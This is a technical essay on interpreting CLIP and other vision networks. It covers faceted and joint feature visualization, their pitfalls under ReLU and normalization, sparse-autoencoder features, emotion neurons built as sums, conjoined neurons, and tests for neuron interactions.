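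The published formula has no separate parameter for the strength of the facet term, but one can replace $w$ with $\lambda w$ and adjust $\lambda$ by hand. No signs flip if every $\lambda w_i$ is at least −1, but a single very negative weight then requires a small $\lambda$, which weakens the steering everywhere. In the table, $\lambda$ could be at most 1/3, which would lower the factor for smiling eyes from 4 to 2. Setting only the weights below −1 to −1 would also prevent the flips, without weakening the steering elsewhere.

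### A facet that starts out switched off

Networks built from ReLU units, such as CLIP's convolutional networks, are piecewise linear. As long as no unit between the probe's layer and the neuron switches on or off, $f(g) = \sum_i v_i g_i + c$ with fixed weights $v_i$ and a constant $c$, so the formula for the linear case holds up to that constant. The weights $v_i$ change when changes to the image switch these units on or off.

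This creates a difficulty when the theme's pathway is off at the start. Suppose a neuron responds to faces only once the evidence for a face exceeds 1, and to text at any level:

$$f(g) = \max(0,\ g_1 - 1) + g_2$$

The face probe has $w = (2, -0.5)$, and the image starts at $g = (0.5, 0.5)$. The face pathway is off, so the gradient is (0, 1). The faceted objective gives the face unit a weight of 0 × (1 + 2) = 0 and the text unit a weight of 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, so the optimizer produces text although the researcher asked for a face. The simple version gives the face unit a weight of 2 from the start, so it can raise $g_1$ past the threshold.

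Once the face pathway is on, the faceted weights become 3 for the face unit and 0.5 for the text unit, and the steering works. Starting from an average photograph of the facet, as in multifaceted feature visualization, could put the picture past the threshold from the beginning. The problem is probably milder in a real network than in this example, because a facet has many pathways, some of which are likely to be on for almost any image. But if a faceted picture doesn't show the theme, the neuron may have no such facet, or the optimizer may never have reached it.

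### The largest CLIP models

Most of the published faceted pictures are of RN50x4. According to the CLIP study, feature visualization was very difficult on the largest CLIP models for reasons that "remain unclear", but the study doesn't name those models.

Some versions of CLIP are vision transformers rather than convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and keeps a list of numbers for each patch. In each block, an attention layer passes information between patches, using three lists per patch called the key, the query and the value. A feed-forward layer then processes each patch separately. In the common ViT-B/16 design, each patch has 768 numbers, which the feed-forward layer expands to 3072 and then reduces back to 768.

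Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, tested which of these numbers can be interpreted from optimized images. They chose one entry of a list and maximized its sum over all patches, which corresponds to the channel objective. Keys, queries and values produced mostly high-frequency noise, with little difference between early and deep layers. The 3072 expanded numbers in the feed-forward layer produced pictures that were much easier to interpret and progressed from textures to objects with depth, as in convolutional networks.

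Their explanation is that a transformer has to store far more than 768 features in 768 numbers, so each number mixes several, while the wider layer has room to keep features apart. This would connect the failures to polysemantic neurons, though they didn't test it directly. They did find that entries in the narrow lists gave roughly meaningful pictures in early layers and tangled ones in deep layers, where the network presumably has more features to store.

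The method that worked for Ghiasi and colleagues was close to the usual one. They ran 400 steps on 8 altered copies of the image at a time, shifting the copies by up to 32 pixels and changing their colours at random. They penalized differences between neighbouring pixels and added random noise that faded to zero by the last step. Each picture took at most 90 seconds.

The transformers they visualized include a CLIP model with a ViT-B/16 image network. The picture for one of its features resembles skulls beside tombstones, and the photographs that activate that feature most include skeletons, zombies and bloody weapons. So feature visualization can work on vision transformers, even when CLIP's training has made the features abstract. But ViT-B/16 is not CLIP's largest version. An individual developer, zer0int, adapted the 2022 code into *CLIP-ViT-Visualization* and states that the tool covers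 every CLIP model. That claim is about which models the program can load and run, and doesn't establish how readable the pictures are.

### Large transformers since 2025

*VITAL* offers a better measurement for large vision transformers, although it tested models trained on ImageNet classes rather than CLIP models. It generated pictures of the classes and measured how often the network under study assigned each picture to the intended class, and how often a separate CLIP model did. The comparison included the Fourier method from *Feature Visualization* and MACO, the variant that optimizes only the phases of the waves. In the table, the first number is the network's own accuracy and the second is CLIP's.

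| Network | Fourier | MACO | VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 21%, 7% | 29%, 13% | 100%, 67% |
| ViT-L/16 | 25%, 2% | 44%, 4% | 100%, 68% |
| ViT-L/32 | 17%, 10% | 25%, 18% | 90%, 56% |

CLIP recognised 65 to 69 percent of the real photographs in the same test, so for two of the three networks it recognised *VITAL*'s pictures about as often as photographs. The older methods did badly on both transformers, but also on ResNet-50, a convolutional network of moderate size, so transformer architecture and large size can't fully explain the poor pictures. The *VITAL* team ran the older methods itself, and other settings might have given better results.

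*VITAL* optimizes a picture so that its activations in several layers have the same distribution of values as those of reference images, rather than maximizing the neuron's response. This discourages patterns that repeat everywhere, because they would produce too many high activations in one channel.

The method still doesn't produce clear images for some classes, such as "scorpion" and "water snake" in ViT-L/32. Its developers list CLIP's vision transformers as future work, so even this newer method doesn't explain why the largest CLIP models were hard to visualize in 2021. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) also applies one framework to both convolutional networks and vision transformers. It maximizes activations as before and includes units in intermediate layers.

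### What normalization does to the filter

Layer normalization would also complicate applying the facet objective to a transformer. It subtracts the average from a list of activations and rescales the list to a standard size. Other interpretability work has had to adapt to it. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) traces groups of connected neurons that represent a concept and measures their importance by removing them. It uses the drop in the class score for convolutional networks but the drop in accuracy for transformers, because normalization can hide changes in the scores that still affect the decision.

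Normalization also weakens the filter in the facet objective. A toy neuron can read only the first of two units, after rescaling:

$$f(g) = \frac{g_1}{\sqrt{g_1^2 + g_2^2}}$$

At $g = (3, 4)$ the response is 0.6. The gradient is (0.128, −0.096), so the contributions are 0.384 for the first unit and −0.384 for the second. The neuron has no weight on the second unit, so that unit would contribute nothing in the linear case. Here its contribution is negative because raising it lowers the rescaled value of the first unit.

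If the probe has weights $w = (0, -3)$, the second unit speaks strongly against the theme. The facet term is then −3 times a negative contribution, which is a reward. In terms of the neuron's response, the whole objective is

$$J = f + 3f(1 - f^2) = 4f - 3f^3$$

This is 1 when the second unit is absent and $f = 1$. Its maximum is about 1.78, at $f = 2/3$, where the second unit is more active than the first. So the best image contains a lot of something that has no effect on the neuron and that the probe weights negatively for the theme. A positive probe weight would instead discourage a unit that belongs to the theme.

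The sign flip from the storm-cloud example now affects every unit in the list, including those with no connection to the neuron. In a real transformer, each block adds its output to a running total, and a neuron depends on that total through many layers, so the effect could be much smaller. *VITAL* suggests AttnLRP, a version of relevance propagation designed for transformers, as a possible next step. Such relevance scores could also replace $g \odot \nabla f$ in the facet term.

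### Steering by theme in 2025 and 2026

Few later methods seem to have used the facet objective in its original form. OpenAI's *clip-featurevis* (2021), a small program for some of the study's diagrams, was last changed on 21 March 2021, 17 days after the study appeared. The objective's most durable part has been the product of activation and gradient, which PURE, DUNE and *VITAL* all use, in this or a closely related form, without a trained probe.

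*VITAL* can also produce a picture for each facet, because the reference images determine what the picture resembles. For a polysemantic channel, it groups 1000 image patches with k-means and uses 50 patches from a group as references. Channel 1524 of a ResNet-50 gave separate pictures of submarines, lotion bottles and bulbuls (songbirds). The themes come from the neuron's top images, so a researcher doesn't have to guess them, but can't test how the neuron would respond to a theme missing from those images.

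The choice of references affects how recognisable the pictures are. When *VITAL* added 20 images from outside the class to the references, the share of pictures that CLIP recognised fell from 67 to 47 percent. The network under study still assigned 99.9 percent of the pictures to the intended class, so the neuron's response alone would not have shown that the references were wrong.

Words can also set the theme. *DEXTER* (2025) optimizes a diffusion model's prompt by passing the gradient from the classifier's response back through the diffusion model. A researcher could in principle fix part of such a prompt to "a photograph of a face" and optimize the rest. This would be easier than collecting photographs and training a probe, but it would lose the filter, because the diffusion model would draw a face whether or not faces contribute to the neuron's response.

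Many recent studies of CLIP and other vision transformers don't optimize pictures. *Granular Concept Circuits* shows what a neuron responds to by cropping real images to the largest region where it is highly active. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) trains sparse autoencoders on an ordinary vision transformer, on DINOv2 and on CLIP, and illustrates some of their features with the image patches that activate them most. The features include ripple patterns, V shapes, hands and watermarks. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2025), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, describe each neuron in text instead. They trace its effect through the later attention layers to the output, and find that the effect is significant for fewer than 2 percent of images.

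Optimized pictures are still used where photographs are less helpful. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) optimizes pictures for sparse autoencoder features inside diffusion models and recovers features for cables, roses, foam and an inward perspective. For a feature that responds to diagonal compositions, the optimized picture shows clear slanted strokes. The study also steered the model itself by changing the feature's strength during image generation, but the resulting images looked generic and showed no consistent diagonal structure. According to the paper, this is because such steering shows what a feature does to later stages, while optimization shows what activates it.

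*The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Modality Dominance Score, which assigns each CLIP feature to the kind of input, images or text, that mainly accounts for it. The score can replace some of the pictures used to separate text and image facets in CLIP. It requires no theme images or optimization, but it doesn't show what the feature's faces or words look like.

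## How CLIP's neurons combine into concepts

A faceted picture shows one side of one neuron. CLIP recognises many more emotions than it has emotion neurons, so researchers also need to know which neurons combine to form each concept. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh's team used pictures, photographs and words to help name the neurons, and the network's weights to find how they combine.

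### Naming the neurons

For each neuron in the last convolutional layer, the team looked at optimized pictures, the photographs that activated it most, and the English words that activated it most when rendered as images. In a sample of 50 neurons, they judged 76 percent to be interpretable and 18 percent to be polysemantic with interpretable facets (see the first section). These percentages are rough because the sample is small. The team puts the interpretable share between 64 and 88 percent, and the same calculation puts the polysemantic share between about 7 and 29 percent.

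*CoE* (2025) reports more polysemanticity in CLIP's ResNet-50 than in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classes. But the test represented each unit by 15 patches from ImageNet photographs, and the researchers suspect that this raised CLIP's score because CLIP was trained on different images. They add that CLIP's training data cover far more subjects, so each unit has to represent more.

Faceted pictures of faces show only part of what CLIP's emotion neurons respond to. RN50x4 has dozens of these neurons, and their face pictures show expressions such as smiling, crying or wide-eyed shock. Most of them also respond to words or scenes. The happiness neuron responds to images of words like "joy". The surprise neuron responds to "OMG!" and stays active when something covers most of the face. A neuron labelled "creative" responds to art studios. Someone who saw only the face pictures would think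 all of these neurons detect only expressions, which is true of just a few, such as one that responds most to the pouting "duckface" and to peace signs.

Optimized pictures also leave out a neuron's weaker responses, because the optimizer looks for the strongest one. To study the weaker ones, the team divided a neuron's range of activations into equal intervals and took the same number of images from each. Someone who didn't know the activations then labelled the images. They labelled more than 400 images for a neuron the team associates with East Africa. Flags, country names and other national symbols caused the strongest responses. The medium responses, which are much more common, seemed to depend mostly on the ethnicity of the people shown. An optimized picture would probably show the flags and miss what usually activates the neuron.

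Still, the researchers sometimes learned something new from the pictures. One of the first pictures for a South Africa neuron contained the text "Imbewu", which turned out to be the title of a South African television drama.

### How a caption weights the image neurons

CLIP's image network and text network meet only at the end, where CLIP scores how well an image matches a text. Before that, the image network has to merge the activations from all positions into one list, using a layer called attention pooling. If one ignores where things are in the image, the score has roughly this form:

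$$\text{score} = \frac{x_{\text{img}}^{\top}\,W\,x_{\text{text}}}{\lVert x_{\text{img}}\rVert\,\lVert x_{\text{text}}\rVert}$$

Here $x_{\text{img}}$ lists the activations of the last layer's neurons, $x_{\text{text}}$ is the text network's output, and $W$ is a fixed matrix from CLIP's weights. The numerator is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in $x_{\text{img}}$ when $x_{\text{text}}$ is fixed, and vice versa. $W x_{\text{text}}$ contains one weight per image neuron, so any sentence defines a weighted sum of neurons.

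Suppose "I feel jealous" gives a weight of 2 to a success neuron, 1.5 to a grumpy neuron and 0 to all others. An image that excites both neurons to 1 gets 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 in the numerator. An image that excites only the success neuron, to 2, gets 4. As in joint optimization, a plain sum can be higher for an image with only one feature. Dividing by the length of $x_{\text{img}}$ gives 3.5/√2 ≈ 2.47 for the first image and 4/2 = 2 for the second, so the full score is higher for the image that contains both. Goh's team concentrated on the numerator and called their approximation "somewhat extreme".

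Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, measured how much such a simplification loses. Attention pooling has several heads, which run in parallel and each choose their own positions in the image. The contribution of neuron $n$ to CLIP's output is

$$r^{n} = \sum_h \Big(\sum_i a_i^h\, z_i^n\Big)\, W^{n,h}$$

where $z_i^n$ is the neuron's activation at position $i$, $a_i^h$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to this position, and $W^{n,h}$ is a fixed direction. If all heads weight the positions alike, the number in brackets is the same for every head. The neuron then always contributes along the single direction $\sum_h W^{n,h}$, as the bilinear formula assumes. If the heads look at different parts of the image, the direction changes from image to image.

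Bu and Gandelsman tested this on RN50x16, a larger relative of RN50x4. RN50x16 classifies 70.7 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly without any training on the classes. With one direction per neuron, accuracy fell to 66.9 percent. Two directions per neuron gave 69.0 percent, four gave 70.0, and one direction for each neuron-head pair restored 70.7. So one direction per neuron preserves most of CLIP's accuracy, although this test is more lenient than the 2021 formula because it lets the amount along each direction vary freely with the image. Some pairs respond to more specific things than their neurons do. For example, one pair belonging to a butterfly neuron responds most to clothing with butterflies on it.

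### Emotions as sums of neurons

Goh's team applied the approximation to a list of emotion words from a feeling wheel, a diagram that psychologists use to name emotions. For each word they wrote three short prompts, such as "i am feeling" followed by the word, and calculated the weights $W x_{\text{text}}$ that each prompt gives to the image neurons. They then trained a sparse logistic regression, a classifier that must tell the emotion words apart using only a few neurons. The neurons it relied on make up the sums:

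| Emotion word | Neurons |
|---|---|
| jealous | success + grumpy |
| bored | relaxed + grumpy |
| surprised | celebration + shock |
| interested | question mark + heart |
| inquisitive | question mark + shocked |
| intimate | soft smile + heart − sick |

The team removed bigram neurons from these results by hand. The regression also captures only differences between the words, so a neuron that supported every emotion equally, such as one for faces, would drop out. Similarly, the face probe in the previous section would give little weight to hair if its comparison images showed dogs. Success plus grumpy therefore describes what separates "jealous" from the other words, and other neurons may support the word too.

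Some neurons in these sums represent things other than emotions. The sum for "powerful" includes a lightning neuron, and the sum for "embarrassed" includes a neuron for the years 2000 to 2012. Others reflect associations that CLIP learned from the internet, such as a neuron for overweight people in "confident" and one for Asian culture in "pressured". Pictures of those neurons would not show these links, which exist only in the weights.

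The team checked the sums because they come from an approximation. They ran CLIP on a blank image, raised the activation of the top neuron in each published sum, and confirmed that the score for the emotion word went up. This shows that CLIP itself, not just the simplified formula, connects that neuron to the word. But they tested only one neuron per sum, so the check gives little evidence about the other neurons or their combined effect. Raising the success neuron's activation would presumably also raise the score for "proud".

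The way the emotion words relate to each other is some indirect evidence that their weights are not mostly noise. The team compressed the weight vectors with non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates each vector as a sum of a few shared patterns. With two patterns, they roughly recovered valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how excited it is), the two standard axes of mood in psychology. With seven, they nearly recovered a well-known list of basic emotions, except that an affection group including both "loving" and "lonely" replaced disgust. However, CLIP's text network could have learned this structure from language alone.

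### Three neurons per ImageNet class

The same team trained a linear classifier to label ImageNet photographs using as few of CLIP's neurons as possible. They forced most of the classifier's weights to zero, leaving an average of three neurons per class. The correct class was among its top five predictions for 56.4 percent of photographs. This is poor by modern standards, but five random guesses would include the correct class only 0.5 percent of the time.

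Many neurons support several related classes. A bird neuron supports bald eagles, magpies and albatrosses, and a string neuron supports guitars, violins and banjos. One less conventional group contains classes related to water. ImageNet's categories form a similar hierarchy, which CLIP never received during training.

The team fitted these weights to ImageNet's labels after CLIP had finished training, so they show that a few neurons carry enough information to separate the classes. The emotion weights instead come from CLIP's own text network and show which neurons CLIP uses when it processes a word.

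Many neurons respond to words in an image, so written text gives another way to test the connections. The neuron for piggy banks also responds to dollar signs. Writing three dollar signs at eight places on each of 1000 ImageNet photographs made CLIP label 36.4 percent of them as piggy banks. Writing the word "trash" made it label 95.4 percent as waste containers, while changing less than 8 percent of the pixels. This shows that the text facet of such a neuron affects classification, since text can push the label toward an object as a photograph of the object would.

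### Weights and pictures answer different questions

A weight shows that CLIP uses a neuron for a concept, but not what the neuron represents. The description "success plus grumpy" is only as accurate as its two labels, which people chose after looking at pictures, photographs and words. If the "success" neuron also responds to something unrelated, the sum includes that too. Gandelsman and colleagues found this problem in CLIP's vision transformers, where a single neuron can represent both ships and cars. They exploited it by generating images that push CLIP toward the wrong class.

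A feature visualization shows what a neuron responds to, but not whether CLIP combines that neuron with another. An optimizer would make an image for the success and grumpy neurons together as easily as for the success and underwater neurons, and neither image would show which pair the text network combines. The weights are therefore better evidence about combinations in CLIP's last layer. Weights between earlier layers are harder to interpret because no text network gives them a meaning.

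OpenAI's researchers described CLIP's concepts as forming a "simple algebra", but they found neither a neuron for San Francisco nor a clean sum for it, such as California plus city. CLIP still often recognised the city, and sometimes the neighbourhood, in the researchers' own photographs. They suspect that CLIP stores this information as a direction spread across many neurons or in some more complex form.

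### Conjoined neurons

The concepts that a polysemantic neuron in CLIP responds to are often suspiciously linked. One neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Others combine Christmas with "ass", and "actor" with "velociraptor". Goh's team proposed the name "conjoined" for such neurons, whose concepts overlap superficially in one facet, the written word, but have nothing in common in the others.

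A Philadelphia/Philippines/Philip neuron falls between detecting one shared feature and detecting two separate things, as 4e:55 in InceptionV1 does with cat heads and cars. A faceted picture with the text theme might show little more than "Phil", which would suggest a single meaning, while pictures with other themes could show unrelated things.

The team offered three tentative explanations. The neuron may be left over from early training, when CLIP could not yet tell the words apart. CLIP may still struggle to tell them apart in some situations, such as very large print. Or sharing a neuron may be an efficient way to store more concepts than there are neurons, an idea known as superposition. The team did not rule out coincidence, because two concepts with many facets have many chances to overlap. Superposition alone would not obviously favour concepts with similar spelling, so if conjoined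 neurons are real, at least one of the other two explanations probably contributes.

In *Sparse CLIP* (2026), Qin, Venhoff and colleagues trained a modified CLIP with a very large number of output features, only about half a percent of which are active at a time, and examined the features after 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 percent of training. One feature first responded to red fruits and assorted creatures, then narrowed to rose hips, and ended as a detector for the dog rose that still responds to the hips. A leftover response like this would support the first explanation, but rose hips grow on dog roses, so the earlier and later meanings are related. Another feature went from "goatee" to Ryan Gosling to David Beckham, which suggests that CLIP can also discard an earlier meaning. As far as these studies show, nobody has yet traced a Philadelphia/Philippines/Philip neuron through training in this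 way.

The effect of spelling is easier to measure in language models. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared neuron activations for pairs of sentences in nine models. Some pairs used the same word with two meanings, such as the bank that lends money and the bank of a river. Others used two different words with the same meaning. In every model, activations overlapped more when the sentences shared a word than when they shared a meaning. In GPT-2, this difference shrank with depth, from 74 percent of the total range of overlap in the early layers to 29 percent in the late ones, as one would expect if the model separates a word's meanings as it processes the text.

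The effect persisted in sparse autoencoders, where 18 to 36 percent of active features responded to both senses of a word. But when Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard polysemanticity score for the effect, only 6.5 to 10.4 percent of the flagged neurons in GPT-2 changed category, which they consider a conservative lower bound. Identical words are also an easier case than "Philip" and "Philadelphia", and CLIP's image network has to recognize the letters, whereas a language model receives words as ready-made units.

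### Image features and text features

More recent studies of CLIP mostly break its output into sparse features rather than studying neurons, then measure how strongly each feature is associated with images or text. In 2021, "multimodal" described a neuron in the image network that responds both to a spider and to a picture of the word "spider". In the newer studies, it describes a feature that is active for photographs in the image network and for captions in the text network, and a feature can have either property without the other.

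Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of CLIP and three other models. Their modality score for feature $k$ is the share of its average activation that comes from images:

$$m_k = \frac{\bar z_k^{\,\text{img}}}{\bar z_k^{\,\text{img}} + \bar z_k^{\,\text{text}}}$$

The scores clustered at 0 (text only) and 1 (images only) in all four models, and almost all the activity came from features near one of these extremes. In SigLIP2, one of the other models, 512 of 4096 features accounted for about 99 percent of the activity. These 512 appeared in almost the same form in five separate training runs.

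Part of the one-sidedness comes from the autoencoder. Suppose a surfboard feature would reach 0.5 on photographs and 0.3 on captions, but the autoencoder sets everything below 0.4 to zero. The feature is then active only on photographs, so its score is 1. Without the cutoff, the score would be 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3), or about 0.63. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that many features point in directions that barely separate images from text, and they attribute the features' one-sided use to this kind of thresholding.

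In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained separate autoencoders on CLIP's embeddings of images and captions, then looked for pairs of features that are active together. A baseball feature for images and one for captions had a correlation of 0.67, but their directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.58, an angle of about 55 degrees. The best single direction between them would capture (1 + 0.58)/2, or 79 percent, of each feature's squared length, while two features would capture all of it. An autoencoder with enough features, trained only to reproduce its input, will therefore give the concept two features, one for images and one for captions.

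Qin and colleagues changed the training objective and got the opposite result. Their features are part of CLIP and are trained by matching images with captions. Feature activations can't be negative, so an image and a caption have a similarity above zero only if at least one feature is active in both. A feature that is active only for images lowers the similarity. By the measure Papadimitriou and colleagues had used, most features were multimodal, already after 1 percent of training. The model and an ordinary CLIP both averaged 75.1 percent on six classification tests, but the model's first choice of image for a caption was right less often (41.8 against 45.5 percent).

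Yan and colleagues also report that most features in CLIP are cross-modal, but their grouping method makes this result likely. They count a feature as image-dominated or text-dominated only if its Modality Dominance Score is more than one standard deviation from the average. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of the features will be classed as cross-modal, whatever the average and spread. The image-dominated and text-dominated groups are more informative. For example, one text-dominated feature responds to captions with strong emotion, while the images that activate it have little in common.

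Other researchers have looked for features that respond to both images and text. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) proposes a training method that encourages an image and its caption to activate the same features. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports verifying more than 120 concepts in both images and text.

These results suggest that ordinary CLIP matches a photograph to a caption through pairs of similar directions, rather than through one vocabulary shared by images and language. A concept such as surfboards can link to a cluster of descriptions. The results don't change the findings about the Spider-Man neuron and similar neurons, because they don't concern how the image network responds to words in a picture.

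### Emotions in newer models

The emotion findings have a partial counterpart in recent vision-language models (language models that accept images). In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied three of these models, including Qwen3-VL. They averaged each model's activations over stories or pictures to get one direction for each of six basic emotions. The main axis of variation among the six directions matched human ratings of valence fairly consistently. The second axis matched arousal well for some sets of stories or pictures and poorly for others. The arousal axis in the 2021 results, which came from short English prompts to a different kind of model, may therefore depend on the prompts.

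Within one model, the story-derived and picture-derived directions for the same emotion had a cosine similarity of only 0.15 to 0.31. Yet both had similar effects when Xing and colleagues added them to the model's activations while it processed a picture of a face. In Qwen3-VL, adding a picture-derived direction raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by 4.96 on average, a factor of about 140 in probability, and lowered the log-probability of the other five emotions by 1.43.

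This test goes further than the 2021 blank-image check because it uses real faces and measures the effect on competing answers. In another test, on Qwen3-VL, the added directions changed the model's answer about emotion for 47 percent of the faces on average, and its answer about gender for 2 percent.

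## Whether a combined picture shows an interaction

Xing and colleagues changed a model's activations and measured how its answers changed. Joint optimization instead changes an image until two neurons respond, without using the layers above those neurons. *Feature Visualization* presented joint pictures as a way to get a sense of how neurons interact. Whether they do this depends on what "interact" means.

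### A sum has no cross term

In the objective $a + b$, one more unit of $a$ adds the same amount whatever the value of $b$. A cross term, as in $a + b + 0.5\,ab$, would make each unit of $a$ add more when $b$ is high. The plain sum has no such term, so the two neurons are connected only through the image, since both have to respond to the same pixels. A joint picture therefore shows whether the two responses fit in one image and what such an image looks like, but not what later layers do with them.

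Earlier layers affect the picture. If the detectors that feed $a$ inhibit the detectors that feed $b$, no image will excite both fully, and the joint score will fall short. But the score also falls short when the two features only compete for the same pixels, and the picture looks much the same in both cases.

A researcher can write a dependence between the neurons into the objective. *Probing the Probes* (2025), a study of linear probes, divides the projection onto a direction $v$ by the length of the activations:

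$$\frac{f(x)\cdot v}{\lVert f(x)\rVert}$$

For a direction halfway between two neurons, cosine similarity is 1 for an image with activations (4, 4) and only 0.71 for an image with activations (10, 0), whereas the plain sum ranks the second image higher. Using cosine similarity would help keep one neuron from dominating. But the dependence between the neurons comes from the researcher's formula, and the layers above still play no part.

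### A test with four responses

Let $c$ be a unit in a later layer, and let A and B be the features that excite the two neurons. The interaction of A and B in $c$ is

$$I = c(\text{A and B}) - c(\text{A}) - c(\text{B}) + c(\text{neither})$$

The last term adds back the value of $c$ when neither feature is present, because the two middle terms subtract it twice. If that value is 2 and each feature adds 4, the result is 10 − 6 − 6 + 2 = 0, as it should be when the features' effects simply add.

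The table takes $a = 4$ when A is present, $b = 4$ when B is present, and 0 otherwise.

| Later unit $c$ | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 5)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | +3 |
| $\max(a, b)$ | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| $\text{ReLU}(a - b)$ | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | −4 |

The unit with the threshold of 5 needs both features, as a car detector might need both wheels and windows. The maximum responds to either feature, and adding the second doesn't increase its response. In the last row, B cancels A. The joint picture of $a$ and $b$ is identical in all four cases, because $c$ doesn't appear in the objective. The maximum and the cancelling unit also have the same interaction for different reasons, so it is better to report all four responses than the interaction alone.

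Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) made the same distinction in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, writing that feature visualization helps show what a network detects, but not how it assembles the pieces into a decision. For the second question they used attribution, which estimates how much each neuron contributes to a later one. They calculated this by multiplying the neuron's activation by the gradient, the same product that the facet term uses.

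That product can't detect an interaction either. At $a = b = 4$, the unit $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 5)$ has a gradient of 1 for each neuron, so each neuron's attribution is 4, although the unit's whole response is 3. If we instead add the features one at a time and credit each with the change it causes, the credit depends on the order, which researchers call path-dependence. If A comes first, it gets 0 and B gets 3, and if B comes first, the credits swap. B's credit when added second minus its credit when added first equals the interaction $I$.

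Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues concluded that path-dependence does not dominate attribution, and so does not make it worthless. The step between adjacent layers is nearly linear, and even across several layers they had found attribution between high-level features near the output much more consistent than attribution to pixels. This is a reason to expect many interactions to be small, but they were reporting their experience with one network, GoogLeNet, and gave no figures.

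An interaction also depends on how strongly the features are present. With $a = b = 2$, the unit with the threshold of 5 does not respond, and the interaction is 0. With $a = b = 4$, the interaction is the whole response. With $a = b = 20$, the unit responds at 35 to both features and at 15 to each alone, so the interaction is 5, a seventh of the response. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, observed that optimized images cause much higher activations than photographs do. Using optimized images in the four-response test could therefore make a unit that needs both features look almost additive.

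### How well two responses fit

The scores can measure fit. Lucid's interpolation notebook has enough numbers to do this for one pair, channels 476 and 460 of layer 4a. They score 1281 and 1673 when each is optimized alone. In another run, one image is used for all six frames of a row, and the total score is 6464.

As the section on interpolation showed, each neuron's weights add up to 3 over the six frames, so

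$$3a + 3b = 6464 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a + b \approx 2155$$

The two solo scores add up to 2954. One image therefore reaches about 73 percent of what the channels reach in two separate images.

I calculated this figure from single runs, and it does not appear in the notebook. The noise looks like a few percent. A second run for channel 476 with the same settings scored 1235 instead of 1281. Optimizing both solo pictures in one batch in the notebook gave a total of 2811 instead of 2954, which raises the share to 77 percent. The comparison is also slightly uneven because the solo images used the Fourier parameterization and the shared image used plain pixels, which may have made its score rise more slowly.

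The shared image's score still implies that at least some of its patches excite both channels. An image full of channel 460's pattern would score 1673 if that pattern left channel 476 at zero, and a collage that gives half its area to each pattern would score about 1477. The shared image scores higher than both. If 460 did not exceed its solo score, 476 kept at least 482 points, or 38 percent of its solo score. Likewise, if 476 did not exceed its solo score, 460 kept at least 52 percent. The solo picture for 460 may already excite 476 to some degree, which the notebook doesn't measure.

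One pair isn't enough to tell whether 73 percent is a lot. Even if it were 100 percent, a later unit could still be any of the four in the table.

### Smoothness and themes from the procedure

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* proposes that a trustworthy display should not mislead viewers about the model. Combined pictures can mislead viewers in several ways, although there is a fair reply to each of these objections.

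The first concerns rows of interpolated frames, where shared parts produce much of the smoothness. In the extreme case, the six identical frames make a perfectly smooth row with no transition. They score 6464, about 87 percent of the 7414 for a real interpolation with shared and unique parts in an earlier Lucid notebook. Shared parts can be defended on the grounds that they only alter the basins of attraction, so each frame is still a valid solution for its own mixture, but this doesn't justify the impression that one thing gradually becomes another.

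The theme of a faceted picture might come from the probe rather than the neuron. The facet term can mostly strengthen only what the neuron already uses, although strongly negative probe weights can cause sign flips. Visualizing the probe by itself provides a further check. *Probing the Probes* did this for probes trained on pool tables, buildings, boats, cars, cats and horses. The pictures showed exaggerated features of each concept and agreed with the photographs that excite the probe most. If a happiness neuron's face picture were hard to tell from a picture of the face probe alone, the neuron would have contributed little to it.

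With a learned generator there is no such filter. Nguyen and colleagues found that their generator could also produce blurred and cut-up images, but that test didn't involve pairs of neurons, and the generator may still be biased toward natural ways of combining two things. Visualizing the same pair without the generator would show which parts of the blend remain.

### Chosen pairs and pairs that never meet

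Layer 4a has 512 channels, which make 130,816 pairs. Published articles show a handful, chosen because they look good. An essay from the research project Explainable Intelligent Systems extends this point to the whole method. Researchers keep a change to the procedure if it makes the pictures easier to understand and drop it otherwise, so human intelligibility acts as a second, unwritten objective. The essay compares this with exploratory analysis in psychology, where analysts who try many variations can't treat the one that worked as a test of a hypothesis. On this view, the pictures show the most intelligible facet of what a unit does, and one can't infer from them that the whole network is intelligible.

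There is some evidence that selection matters less than one might fear, at least for single neurons. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well people understand a channel from its pictures in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. People did slightly better on channels hand-picked for being interpretable than on random ones, but the difference wasn't significant. The test had few participants, so it could have missed a modest effect. The result also doesn't carry over to pairs, because a good blend requires the two features to be compatible as well as clear.

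Optimization also combines features that photographs hardly ever contain together, as in a joint picture for a cat-face neuron and a car-front neuron. If a later unit computes $\max(a, b)$, its interaction of −4 is a true property of the function, but it makes no difference to the images the network normally processes. Still, the reason to optimize images is to go beyond photographs. An artificial combination can show how the network would respond to unusual images, as long as readers don't take it as evidence of how the network responds to ordinary ones.

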